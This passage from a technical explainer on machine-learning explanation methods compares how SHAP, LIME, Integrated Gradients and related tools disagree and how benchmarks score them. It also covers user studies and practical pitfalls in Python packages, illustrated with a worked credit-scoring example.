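GRANITE finds such splits automatically. It builds a decision tree over the inputs, and at each step it chooses the split that most reduces the difference between two explanations. The developer limits the tree's depth to keep the groups few enough to read.

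Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals with three kinds of model. When they compared individual curves with partial dependence, GRANITE split the data by working day and hour. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and a single average curve had mixed the two patterns. Across several pairs of methods, 21% to 42% of the original disagreement remained after one split, and 2% to 16% remained after up to three levels of splits, which create at most eight groups.

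This doesn't show which of the original answers was right. In the credit example, a split on years in the job would put the applicant in a group whose value for years is always 1. If the baseline is someone in that group with no income, occlusion, the LIME-style fit, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give (5, 0). Gradient times input doesn't use a baseline, so it still gives (5, 6). The other four agree because the developer has restricted the comparison to people with the same value for years.

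Still, "among people with a long time in the job, income is worth 5 points" is a clear statement, and probably more useful than arguing over 3.5 versus 3. The approach works best when effects change abruptly. If they change smoothly, a developer may need too many groups to read easily. GRANITE doesn't cover gradient methods, so it can't reconcile SHAP with SmoothGrad, for example.

### When accurate models get different explanations

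The comparisons so far have mostly kept the model the same and changed the method. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used SHAP throughout and changed the model. The study trained four kinds of tree ensemble and one linear model, logistic regression, on 24 datasets. The five models had similar average accuracies, between 79% and 83%. The study compared their SHAP rankings for cases where all five predicted the same class.

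In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both XGBoost, one of the tree models, and the logistic regression classed as high-risk, the main factor was previous convictions with XGBoost but age with the logistic regression.

A linear model can't multiply features together, so it has to represent an interaction some other way, such as by giving more weight to related features. Thackshanaramana argues that this causes the gap, and it probably does cause part of it.

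However, the models were less alike than the phrase "identical predictions" suggests. Two models predict the same class even if one gives a 51% probability of high risk and the other 99%, but SHAP explains the scores behind the class, which differ. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so its comparisons between model types changed the SHAP program as well as the model. When the study used LIME for both model types, on five datasets, the gap between the average correlations shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

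A further experiment used the same training data for every model, to rule out chance differences. Two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and the logistic regression. A perfect correlation suggests that the seed barely affected the model, so this is a weak control. Seeds do matter for neural networks, pairs of which had an average correlation of only 0.55 in a separate test.

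The credit models f and f* give every real applicant exactly the same score, yet their marginal Shapley values for income are 2.125 and −2.875. Each value is correct for its own model. The bank should give the applicant the explanation for the model that made the decision, but it shouldn't present that explanation as a fact about who repays loans, because the explanation for an equally good model could be different.

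A bank that has trained several models can check how much the choice of model matters. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models that give an applicant the same prediction. A fifth model agreed 89% of the time when the average over four models was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when the average was below 0.5. The cut-offs come from the same data as these results, so they may work less well on other data.

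### When disagreement is a sign of error

Disagreement points to an error when two results should be the same number. If a developer runs KernelSHAP twice with the same settings and gets different rankings, at least one ranking is wrong, and more samples should make them agree. KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP should also match, apart from sampling noise, if they explain the same output with the same background data. If they don't, one of the programs has a bug or the developer has overlooked a setting.

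Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a less clear case. It can give different values for two trees that compute the same function. At least one of these results is misleading for someone who wants to know what the function does, but both may be right for someone who wants to know how each tree handles missing information.

Two methods can give the same feature opposite signs without either being wrong. For model B, from the impossibility theorem's example, the income attribution is +2 and the gradient is −1. The attribution is positive because the applicant's income added 2 points to the score compared with having no income, and the gradient is negative because a little more income would lower the score.

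The data scientist who saw bankruptcy count both for and against a loan denial may have found a case like this or a real fault. To find out which, a developer can turn each explanation into a prediction about the model, such as "without the bankruptcy, the probability of denial would fall". Querying the model once with the bankruptcy removed and everything else unchanged shows whether that prediction is true. If the two explanations lead to the same prediction, or to predictions about different changes, they may not conflict.

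## Can a score show which method is best?

A developer can check a single claim in an explanation by querying the model. To compare methods, researchers score each method's explanations and average the scores over many inputs. Most scores measure faithfulness, stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) or simplicity (whether a few features get most of the credit).

### One measure of each

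The usual test of faithfulness is **deletion**. A program removes the features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and averages the model's outputs. A low average is good, because removing the features that matter most should make the output fall quickly. For our applicant, removing income first gives outputs of 5, 0, 0 and 0 with none, one, two and three features removed, an average of 1.25. Gradient times input ranks years in the job first, which gives 5, 2, 0 and 0, an average of 1.75.

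Deletion uses only the order of the features. **Infidelity** also uses the sizes of the attributions:

infidelity = average of [ Σ φ(i)·I(i) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here φ(i) is the attribution of feature i, and I(i) is the amount by which the test lowers that feature. Suppose the test removes income alone, years alone or both, each a third of the time. The score falls by 5, 3 and 5. The Shapley values predict falls of 3.5, 1.5 and 5, so the squared errors are 2.25, 2.25 and 0, and the infidelity is their average, 1.5.

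A stability measure is how far the attributions move when the input changes slightly. Many such measures take the largest movement over several small changes, but one is enough here. If years in the job drop from 1 to 0.9, the Shapley values move from (3.5, 1.5) to about (3.2, 1.2), a distance of 0.40.

For simplicity, a common measure is the entropy of the attributions:

entropy = −Σ p(i)·ln p(i)

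where p(i) is feature i's share of the total, ignoring signs. It is 0 when one feature gets all the credit and highest when every feature gets the same. In all four columns of this table, lower is better.

| Method | Deletion | Infidelity | Movement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.75 | 15 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion | 1.25 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| LIME-style fit | 1.25 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
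| Shapley values | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The LIME-style fit scores best on infidelity, but only because of how the test altered the inputs. The choice of alterations nearly determines which method scores best. If the test removes one feature at a time and never both, occlusion has an infidelity of exactly 0. If it removes both features far more often than either one alone, the Shapley values are the best possible attributions. If it changes the features by only 0.01, gradient times input scores best.

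The other two columns, stability and simplicity, don't measure whether an explanation matches the model. An explanation that gave every applicant the same numbers would be perfectly stable, and one that gave all the credit to neighbourhood wealth would be perfectly simple, even though the model ignores that feature. Instability in the model can also lower a faithful method's stability score, because if the model reacts sharply to a tiny change in the input, the explanation has to change too. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) therefore proposes a measure meant to separate a method's instability from the network's.

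Even two measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this can happen with any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how much the model's output falls when only the features named in the explanation are kept (less is better), and comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those features are removed (more is better).

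Suppose a bank gives 5 points to anyone with both a high income and a long time in the job, and 3 points to anyone else who has a guarantor. An applicant who has all three gets 5 points. With only the guarantor, the applicant would get 3 points, and with only the high income, 0, so "guarantor" is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing the guarantor doesn't change the score, while removing the high income lowers it by 2 points, so "income" is better by comprehensiveness.

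Shanklin and Biega's group conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't settle these choices, and that whoever runs the evaluation has to justify them by the explanation's purpose. That seems right. For example, if an applicant asks what would have happened without the guarantor, the explanation should be judged on comprehensiveness.

### Deleting pixels, and retraining afterwards

A more basic problem with deleting parts of an image is that a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, so its predictions may fail whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%,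 so most of the useful information was still there.

Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged images.
4. Measure its accuracy. The further it has fallen, the better the explanation method.

This takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 variants of explanation methods, Hooker and Erhan's team made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than deleting pixels at random. Two methods did far better than random: VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging.

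One problem with ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one being explained. In the bank's data, a model retrained without income would use neighbourhood wealth instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would give a low score to an explanation that correctly named income. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy until all of them are removed, so they test several levels of removal.

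The holes can also reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the program deletes the object. The retrained network then learns to use the position of the hole and stays accurate, so the good explanation gets a bad score. Their alternative, ROAD, fills the holes so that they are hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

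However, blurring a map can improve its score on both tests without making it more informative. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps without using the model or the image, so the blurring couldn't add any information about the model. The blurred maps got better average scores in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. On bird photographs, deleting half the picture as one random rectangle cut accuracy after retraining to 28%, compared with 71% for deleting the same number of scattered pixels. Hooker and Erhan's team had noticed that their two best-scoring methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of that advantage may come from the shape of the maps. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR but report each method's score together with how smooth its maps are.

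Another approach is to train the model on damaged images before the test. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) masks patches of the training images independently of their content, so the gaps are not new to the model and their positions carry no information about the image. This solves both problems if the model can be trained this way, but a bank or hospital usually has to explain a model that is already in use. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and fills the gaps with plausible content.

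### LATEC

LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues, is the largest comparison for visual data. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six stability and three simplicity. It uses three datasets each of images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three networks per dataset.

For images, fourteen of the methods work on all nine networks and three work only on the three transformers, which makes 135 pairings (14 × 9 + 3 × 3). Each pairing gets 20 scores, or 2,700 scores. The 3D scans add another 2,700, and point clouds add 2,160 because Grad-CAM and two related methods are left out. The total is 7,560 combinations.

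The metrics use different scales, so averaging the raw scores would make little sense. Klein and colleagues turned them into ranks:

1. For each metric, take a method's median score on every pairing of dataset and network.
2. Average those medians within one kind of data.
3. Rank the methods on each metric separately.
4. Report each method's average rank for faithfulness, stability and simplicity, along with how widely its ranks vary.

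They also tested whether the metrics agreed about a method more than random rankings would. For images, KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP (a version of DeepLIFT that uses several baselines) passed in a large majority of cases. Occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT passed in only about 27%, and around 10% would pass by chance at the significance level used. But passing doesn't mean a method is good. KernelSHAP passed mostly because the metrics agreed that it did badly, with a rank of 11th or lower on ten of the 11 faithfulness metrics.

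The simplicity metrics agreed with one another almost completely, but Klein and colleagues distrust them. Grad-CAM's maps, which show a few soft blobs, look simple to a person, yet the metrics ranked them as complex. The metrics treat every pixel separately and do not measure whether the marked pixels are next to each other. For example, if 500 scattered pixels share the credit equally, the entropy is ln 500, or about 6.2. If one smooth patch of 10,000 pixels shares it equally, the entropy is about 9.2, so the patch counts as more complex.

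Klein and colleagues found that Expected Gradients performed best overall and was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability, and they recommend trying it first. None of the 18 earlier comparisons they reviewed had included it. On images, however, it ranked last of 17 for simplicity, and DeepLIFT SHAP had a slightly better average rank for faithfulness. On point clouds, its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, just below the middle.

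Other methods' ranks changed much more. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images and the best on point clouds. But rankings were fairly consistent across datasets of the same kind.

LATEC doesn't include tabular data of the kind a bank uses. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) compared six methods on about 50 tabular datasets. For neural networks, Shapley values estimated by sampling came first on at least 59% of the datasets for each of four faithfulness metrics. LIME usually gave the simplest explanations, and plain gradients most often gave the most stable ones. The comparison didn't include Expected Gradients.

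That result is more useful to the bank, but the metrics removed a feature by setting it to zero, which favours methods that work by removing features, as in Han and colleagues' tests. Ranking first can also mean very little, because the scores can be close. On one dataset of diamond prices, the six methods' infidelity scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.107, with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.004 over repeated runs.

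Later work has found more settings that change the result. Some tests compare a heat map with a region an expert has outlined, such as a lesion, and someone must decide how bright a pixel has to be to count as marked. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), that threshold alone can reverse the ranking of methods. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) adds plausibility to LATEC's ranking scheme and favors methods that do well on both plausibility and faithfulness. This is sensible if doctors have to read the maps, but a faithful map of a model that has learned the wrong thing should look implausible.

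### Scoring maps that explain nothing

LATEC ranks methods against each other and doesn't include fake explanations, so it can't show whether even the best method is good. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) does include them. It applies 14 metrics to maps from nine real methods and three fake ones that don't use the model: random noise, an edge detector, and a fixed blob in the centre of every picture.

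No faithfulness metric consistently put all three dummies at the bottom. Pixel flipping, a form of deletion, ranked random noise well on one of the networks. Another metric ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset. Changing the replacement colour from black to white or to random values also reordered the methods, sometimes so much that the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.2. Stassin and colleagues recommend testing with several replacement values.

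The blob never changes, so by definition it got a perfect score on the stability metrics. The edge detector also scored among the best methods on one of them, which is harder to defend. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite images, found that a random map beat every real method on one stability metric for two of three datasets.

Sarpong and Commey draw the usual conclusion that people should report several metrics and where they disagree. This helps prevent people from picking whichever metric suits them, but the average of ten metrics that are vulnerable to noise is still vulnerable to it.

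### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing methods on cases where they already know the right answer. They build a model by hand, or make data in which only certain features matter, and check whether a method finds those features. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a collection of such tests, modelled on the unit tests programmers use to check small pieces of code.

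Testing explanations against a known correct answer can reveal definite errors, such as credit given to a feature that a hand-built model never uses. Stefanowski describes experiments by Guidotti in which methods that imitated the model well still missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights, errors that a score for imitation alone would not have revealed.

If the researchers plant the answer in the data and then train a model, they can't be sure the model learned it. High accuracy makes this likely but doesn't prove it, because the model may rely on a correlated feature instead, as the bank's model could rely on neighbourhood wealth.

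Even in a hand-built model, credit can be divided among the inputs in more than one way, as with the applicant's 5 points. The test's author therefore has to choose a baseline and a rule for sharing credit, and a method that makes the same choices will get a perfect score. For example, the "true" values in XAI-Units mostly assume a baseline of zero.

### Do explanations help people?

A developer may care more about whether the explanations are useful to someone than about any of these scores. Few papers check this, as the earlier counts of user studies show. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of the papers said that explanations serve users, but most of them had not run a user study.

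In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more correct explanations lead to better understanding. Their 200 participants saw graphs of a signal over time and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each one. Highlighting was meant to show which part of the signal the AI had used, and it overlapped with the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then made 20 predictions without it.

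Participants' accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but it was no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only in the group with perfect explanations, so asking users whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them.

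This was one artificial task, chosen so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. It is still better evidence than earlier studies that compared real methods, because maps from different methods also differ in appearance. According to Baer and colleagues, those studies found no clear link between faithfulness scores and how well people performed. A slightly higher benchmark score may therefore make no difference to users, though a badly wrong explanation probably does.

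Whether explanations improve people's decisions depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two controlled experiments. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts but added little when people judged whether a review was positive. People can already read the tone of a review, so highlighted words give them little new information.

Simpler information can help people as much as an explanation. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people working alone classified 78% of cases correctly. People who also saw an AI's decisions got 79%, which wasn't a significant gain, but those who were also shown the AI's confidence got 82.5%, which was a significant gain. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes research in which explanations didn't help significantly more than showing the model's confidence.

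Two small studies leave the question open. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who worked with an AI agent did somewhat better without explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen (2026) found that 42 people using an interpretable model made better predictions than the model. It made no difference whether they got help from a chat assistant or from a set of questions and answers. Both groups had explanations, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

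### Using a ranking for your own model

A benchmark ranking is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist if the benchmark used the same kind of data. The bank's developer should give more weight to BEExAI than to LATEC, and could start with sampled Shapley values. The ranking averages over many models and people, so it doesn't show that sampled Shapley values will be the most faithful for this bank's model, let alone for one applicant. Software that tunes explanation methods to such scores has the same limits.

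The developer can run a similar comparison on the bank's own model in an afternoon, since a table has few features and each query takes little compute. The test should change the inputs in a way that matches the question the explanation has to answer. If applicants will ask what a slightly higher income would do, the test should change income slightly, because setting it to zero would measure something else. The developer can also include two fake attributions, one random and one that is the same for every applicant. If either scores close to the real methods, the test can't tell real attributions from fake ones. If the ranking of the methods changes with the baseline or between repeated runs, the test hasn't shown which method is best.

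None of this shows whether the explanations help the bank's staff. To test that, the developer could give some loan officers the attributions and others only the model's estimated probability of default, then compare how many of the model's mistakes each group catches.

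## What goes wrong when developers install and run the tools?

The bank's developer needs a program to compute the attributions that loan officers will see. Most developers install an existing package, usually for the programming language Python, and give it their model. Sometimes the package stops with an error message. It can also produce a normal-looking chart of wrong numbers, which is worse because nobody looks for the cause.

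### Nine packages

Eight of the packages below produce explanations, and Quantus mainly scores them. PyTorch and TensorFlow are libraries for building neural networks.

| Package | What it mainly offers | What it works with | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and their plots | any model, with faster programs for trees | MIT |
| LIME | LIME for tables, text and images | any model that returns predictions | BSD |
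| Captum | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion | PyTorch | BSD |
| InterpretML | interpretable models, plus some post-hoc methods | mostly tables | MIT |
| Alibi | anchors, counterfactuals, ALE, Integrated Gradients | depends on the method | Business Source License |
| AIX360 | rules, typical examples, counterfactual-style explanations | depends on the method | Apache |
| DALEX | permutation importance, partial dependence, attributions | any model in R or Python | GPL |
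| Quantus | scores for explanations | PyTorch, TensorFlow | LGPL |
| Zennit | layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | PyTorch | LGPL |

A package may reject a model that seems compatible. According to Zennit's *Getting started*, the software replaces the gradients of PyTorch's standard building blocks, so the whole model, including its activation functions, has to be made of those blocks. A developer who wrote an activation function as an ordinary function call has to rewrite that part of the model first. LRP can also give different results for different arrangements of the same layers. Zennit therefore includes helper programs that convert a model to a standard form, but the developer has to pick the right one.

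Installing a package doesn't always install all its methods. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, a page of Alibi's documentation, warns that users may have to install an extra TensorFlow component before the integrated gradients method works.

A package's licence can also rule it out. Captum's BSD licence lets a company build it into a closed product. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists Zennit under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the modified code. Alibi's licence allows free use for testing but not in production, so the bank would need a commercial agreement with Seldon, the company behind it.

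It can be hard to tell whether someone still maintains a package. Peter and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in December 2025. They found that Quantus had last changed that July and that XTSC-Bench, a package for testing explanations of time series, had not changed since October 2023. Zennit's developers were still active in January 2026, when *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) described it and two companion programs. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists ten releases and 265 open issues for Captum, but the open issues don't prove neglect, because popular packages attract more reports.

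Updating an explanation package can also change the explanations it produces. SHAP's current rule for choosing between the two TreeSHAP settings dates from version 0.47, so a bank that updates SHAP could give an applicant different reasons even if its model stays the same. A bank that has to reproduce an old explanation needs to record the package version along with the model.

### What developers ask for help with

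The best evidence on everyday problems comes from *Exploring the black box*, a study by Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025) of questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They first searched GitHub to find out which tools people use, and got 7,840 projects. Fifty of these had 80% of the stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Removing books, courses and other material that isn't software left 35 tools. SHAP had 19,819 stars and LIME 10,776, together more than a third of the stars for all 35.

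They then collected 999 questions, asked between 2015 and 2023 on three of the network's sites. A program grouped the questions into ten topics by their vocabulary, and the researchers sorted the topics into six categories. They also read a sample of about 280 questions to find narrower themes.

| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 38% | SHAP doesn't accept a model built with PySpark |
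| Feature interpretation | 20% | XGBoost's own importance score disagrees with SHAP |
| Visualisation | 14% | a SHAP plot won't save as an image |
| Model analysis | 14% | Grad-CAM gives credit to the zeros that pad a signal |
| Concepts and applications | 7% | why do we need explainable AI? |
| Data management | 6% | does SHAP's background data need standardising? |

Many of these problems have little to do with explanation. Developers lacked the tools to build a package, ran out of memory, or had incompatible library versions. The two largest narrow themes were changing the look of a plot and errors in setting up and running the tools, each at 8.7% of the sample.

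About three quarters of the questions were tagged with a particular package, and SHAP accounted for 67% of those. The next table also includes ELI5, which is another explanation package; Yellowbrick, which draws diagnostic charts of models; and AIF360, which checks models for unfairness. The table's question counts are calculated from the shares that Sayyadnejad and colleagues report.

| Package | Questions (approx.) | Without an accepted answer |
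|---|---|---|
| LIME | 110 | 85% |
| DALEX | 20 | 80% |
| SHAP | 500 | 70% |
| Yellowbrick | 73 | 63% |
| ELI5 | 28 | 57% |
| AIF360 | 13 | 46% |

A question without an accepted answer may still have been answered, because the person who asked may get a good reply and never mark it as accepted. Some of the figures also come from very few questions. DALEX had the longest median wait for an accepted answer, at 221 hours, but that median is based on about four answers. Among the narrow themes, clashes between library versions had the highest share of questions without an accepted answer, at 94%, or about 16 of 17.

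The result for LIME is more reliable. Nearly half of its questions (47%) were about getting the package to work with a particular model, compared with 12% for SHAP. That may be why so few have an accepted answer, since a stranger can't easily reproduce a problem that depends on someone else's model. Questions about interpreting neural networks also often lacked an accepted answer (86%), while questions about plots had the lowest share without one (61%).

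The study can't show whether Captum, Alibi or Zennit cause less trouble. The researchers searched for questions by tag, and only five of the 35 popular tools on their GitHub list had their own tag. Questions about the other 30 were included only if they had a more general tag, so SHAP's large share partly reflects the search method. The data also end in 2023, and a developer today would probably take an error message to an AI assistant first.

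New releases may bring new problems. The number of questions peaked between July and October 2022, just after SHAP version 0.41.0 came out in June, but Sayyadnejad and colleagues did not test whether the release caused the peak.

### How long one explanation takes

Suppose the bank's model uses 20 features and takes a thousandth of a second to score one applicant. Computing exact Shapley values by trying every combination of features takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 calls to the model. KernelSHAP might sample 2,000 combinations. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps requires 50 gradients, each assumed to take three times as long as a score.

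| Method | Work with one baseline | Time | Time with 100 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 calls | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 combinations | 2,000 calls | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 gradients | 0.15 seconds | 15 seconds |

These times are for one applicant. For 10,000 applicants and 100 baselines, Integrated Gradients would take about 42 hours, KernelSHAP 23 days and exact Shapley values 33 years. The bank could avoid most of this computation with TreeSHAP if its model consisted of trees.

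Real programs are usually faster than this because they process many inputs at once, but this takes memory. Unless the user sets a limit, Captum puts all the steps for all the inputs into a single batch. With 50 steps, 100 colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels become a batch of 5,000 pictures. At four bytes per value, these fill about 3 gigabytes before the network has computed anything. A developer who runs out of memory can set a smaller internal batch size, which gives the same result, apart from rounding, but takes longer.

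### The same method in two libraries

A program can also finish quickly and without any error, yet return something the developer didn't expect. Peter and colleagues found such a case when they compared implementations of the same method. They trained a network to distinguish heart recordings that show right bundle branch block, the conduction fault mentioned earlier, from healthy ones. The network classified 97% of the test recordings correctly. They then explained its predictions for 443 recordings with Integrated Gradients, once through Captum and once through Zennit. Both runs used a zero baseline and 50 steps.

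The two libraries used the same method and the same stated settings, but they ranked the points of a recording in almost unrelated orders. The average rank correlation was −0.14, and none of the 443 recordings had a correlation above 0.5.

The results agreed somewhat better on the most important points. Peter and colleagues took the top 5% from each result and divided the number of shared points by the number that appeared in either list. The average was 0.26, which corresponds to two lists sharing about 41% of their points. Two random lists would score about 0.03.

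In the example shown, only Zennit's result marked the M-shaped wave that cardiologists associate with this fault. That doesn't prove its result is correct, because the network may have relied on something a cardiologist would ignore.

Four other methods (plain gradients, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution) gave identical explanations in different packages once the settings matched. The test covered only five methods and one network, so it shows that such a conflict can happen but not how common it is. Peter and colleagues also cite earlier work in which scores for explanations varied between packages. They found no such difference themselves, but only one score was available in two of their packages.

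### Looking for the cause

Peter and colleagues do not explain the conflict over Integrated Gradients. The libraries' documentation suggests several possible causes.

The number of steps is an unlikely cause. Captum uses 50 by default and Zennit 20, but the test used 50 for both. Even 20 evenly spaced steps would give a total of about 5.23 for the applicant's credit score of 5, an error far too small to scramble a ranking.

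A more likely cause is the choice of output. For a model with several outputs, users of Captum name the one they want to explain, such as the probability of a fault. According to Zennit's *Using Attributors*, users can do the same there, but if they don't, the program weights the gradients by the model's own outputs. In the credit example, which has one output, the default would replace the usual calculation for income with

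∫₀¹ (2α + 3α³)·(2 + 3α²) dα = 6.5

where the first bracket is the score at each point on the way from the baseline to the applicant. Years in the job would get 6 by the same calculation. The ordinary result is (3, 2), so income's share of the total would fall from 60% to 52%.

The two libraries also describe the last step of the method differently. By default, Captum multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. Zennit's documentation describes the result as a path integral of the gradients and doesn't mention this multiplication. That may just be loose wording, but if Zennit did skip the multiplication, the explanation of a heart recording could change a lot, because the voltage swings above and below zero and multiplying reverses the gradient's sign wherever the voltage is negative.

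The cause may lie outside both libraries. Peter and colleagues ran Captum through a package for time series, TSInterpret, and Zennit through another, SIGN-XAI-2. TSInterpret normalises results by default, according to FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik's *TSR*. The introductory example on Ecosyste.ms also combines Integrated Gradients with Temporal Saliency Rescaling, which multiplies separate scores for time steps and channels. Rescaling by time step or dropping the minus signs could change the ranking, but multiplying every result by the same positive number would not.

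If one program reported attributions without their signs, the results would be much like those in the test. If positive and negative attributions were also equally common and equally large, the rank correlation would be about 0 and the overlap of the top 5% about 0.33. The observed values were −0.14 and 0.26. This explanation is only a guess from the pattern, and someone would have to run the code to confirm it.

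A developer can catch several of these errors by adding up the attributions, which for Integrated Gradients should equal the change in output from the baseline. Captum can report any difference between the two. In the credit example, the output-weighted attributions would add up to 12.5 instead of 5. Without the multiplication, an applicant with an income of 0.5 and years of 1 would get attributions of 3 and 1, which add up to 4 although the score is 2.5. The developer should do this check before another package normalises the numbers.

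### Defaults and documentation

Even with a single library, the same call can return different results. If a developer doesn't supply a baseline, Captum uses zero for every feature. The meaning of zero depends on how the bank prepared its data. Many developers first subtract the average from each column, so that zero stands for an average applicant instead of someone with no income and no years in the job. If the average is 0.5, the same line of code returns (1.875, 1.75) instead of (3, 2).

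The documentation doesn't always make clear what a default does. According to Zennit's reference pages, occlusion by default hides everything outside a sliding window, but according to its how-to guide, it hides everything inside the window. For the credit score, with income as the window, the score would be 2 if the reference pages are right and 0 if the guide is.

Developers can also misread the terminology. Captum notes that some of the literature calls attributions "global" if they include multiplication by the input and "local" if they don't. Both kinds explain a single prediction, so a developer who wants to explain the whole model could easily turn on the wrong option.

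The safest remedy is to test a new package on a model whose correct attributions the developer already knows. The credit formula takes a few lines to code, and the attributions each method should return for it are easy to work out by hand. The developer can then spot a mismatch within minutes, before anyone relies on an explanation of the real model.

### Reading the plots

Developers can misread a tool's output even when it is correct. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 to learn how they use SHAP and InterpretML to find common problems in models. Many trusted the tools too much or used them in ways the tools don't support, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Since these participants build models for a living, loan officers and applicants would probably do no better.

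The study covers two packages as they were in 2020, and better plots or training might have helped users since then. In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, some people who predicted the AI's decisions well were also wrong about what it was using, though that experiment wasn't a replication.

The Stack Exchange questions show some of the same confusion. About 17% of the questions about SHAP concerned how to calculate or understand its values. The people who asked them knew they were confused, but Kaur's findings suggest that many others never notice.

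One of those questions was how to convert SHAP values back into ordinary units when a model predicts the logarithm of a quantity. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a house price, starts from a baseline of £250,000, and gives two features SHAP values of 0.1 and 0.2. Converted to pounds separately, they add about £26,300 and £55,400, or £81,700 in total. But the model's prediction is £87,500 above the baseline, because adding effects on the logarithm multiplies their effects on the price. The bar chart doesn't show this discrepancy, so a developer who converts each bar separately may not notice it.

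## How can a developer choose a method?

Most people seem to pick an explanation method because it is easy to run or because others use it. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method, and 52.9% cited easy implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, and 29.4% rigorous research and testing. They mentioned feature attribution 24 times, across 16 techniques.

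Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not known which method to choose. Eight had never checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

The sample is small, and people who find explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Twenty-four respondents were academics and only six worked in industry. The counts for ease and popularity differed by two answers, so the survey can't show which matters more. It does suggest that research evidence guides only a minority of choices.

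### Starting from the question

A developer can start with the question a user wants answered. In 2020 Liao and colleagues published a question bank, a list of typical questions that people ask about AI systems, and matched the questions to kinds of explanation. The developer finds the question in the bank closest to the user's and sees which kinds of explanation could answer it. The bank does not specify which program to run or which settings to use.

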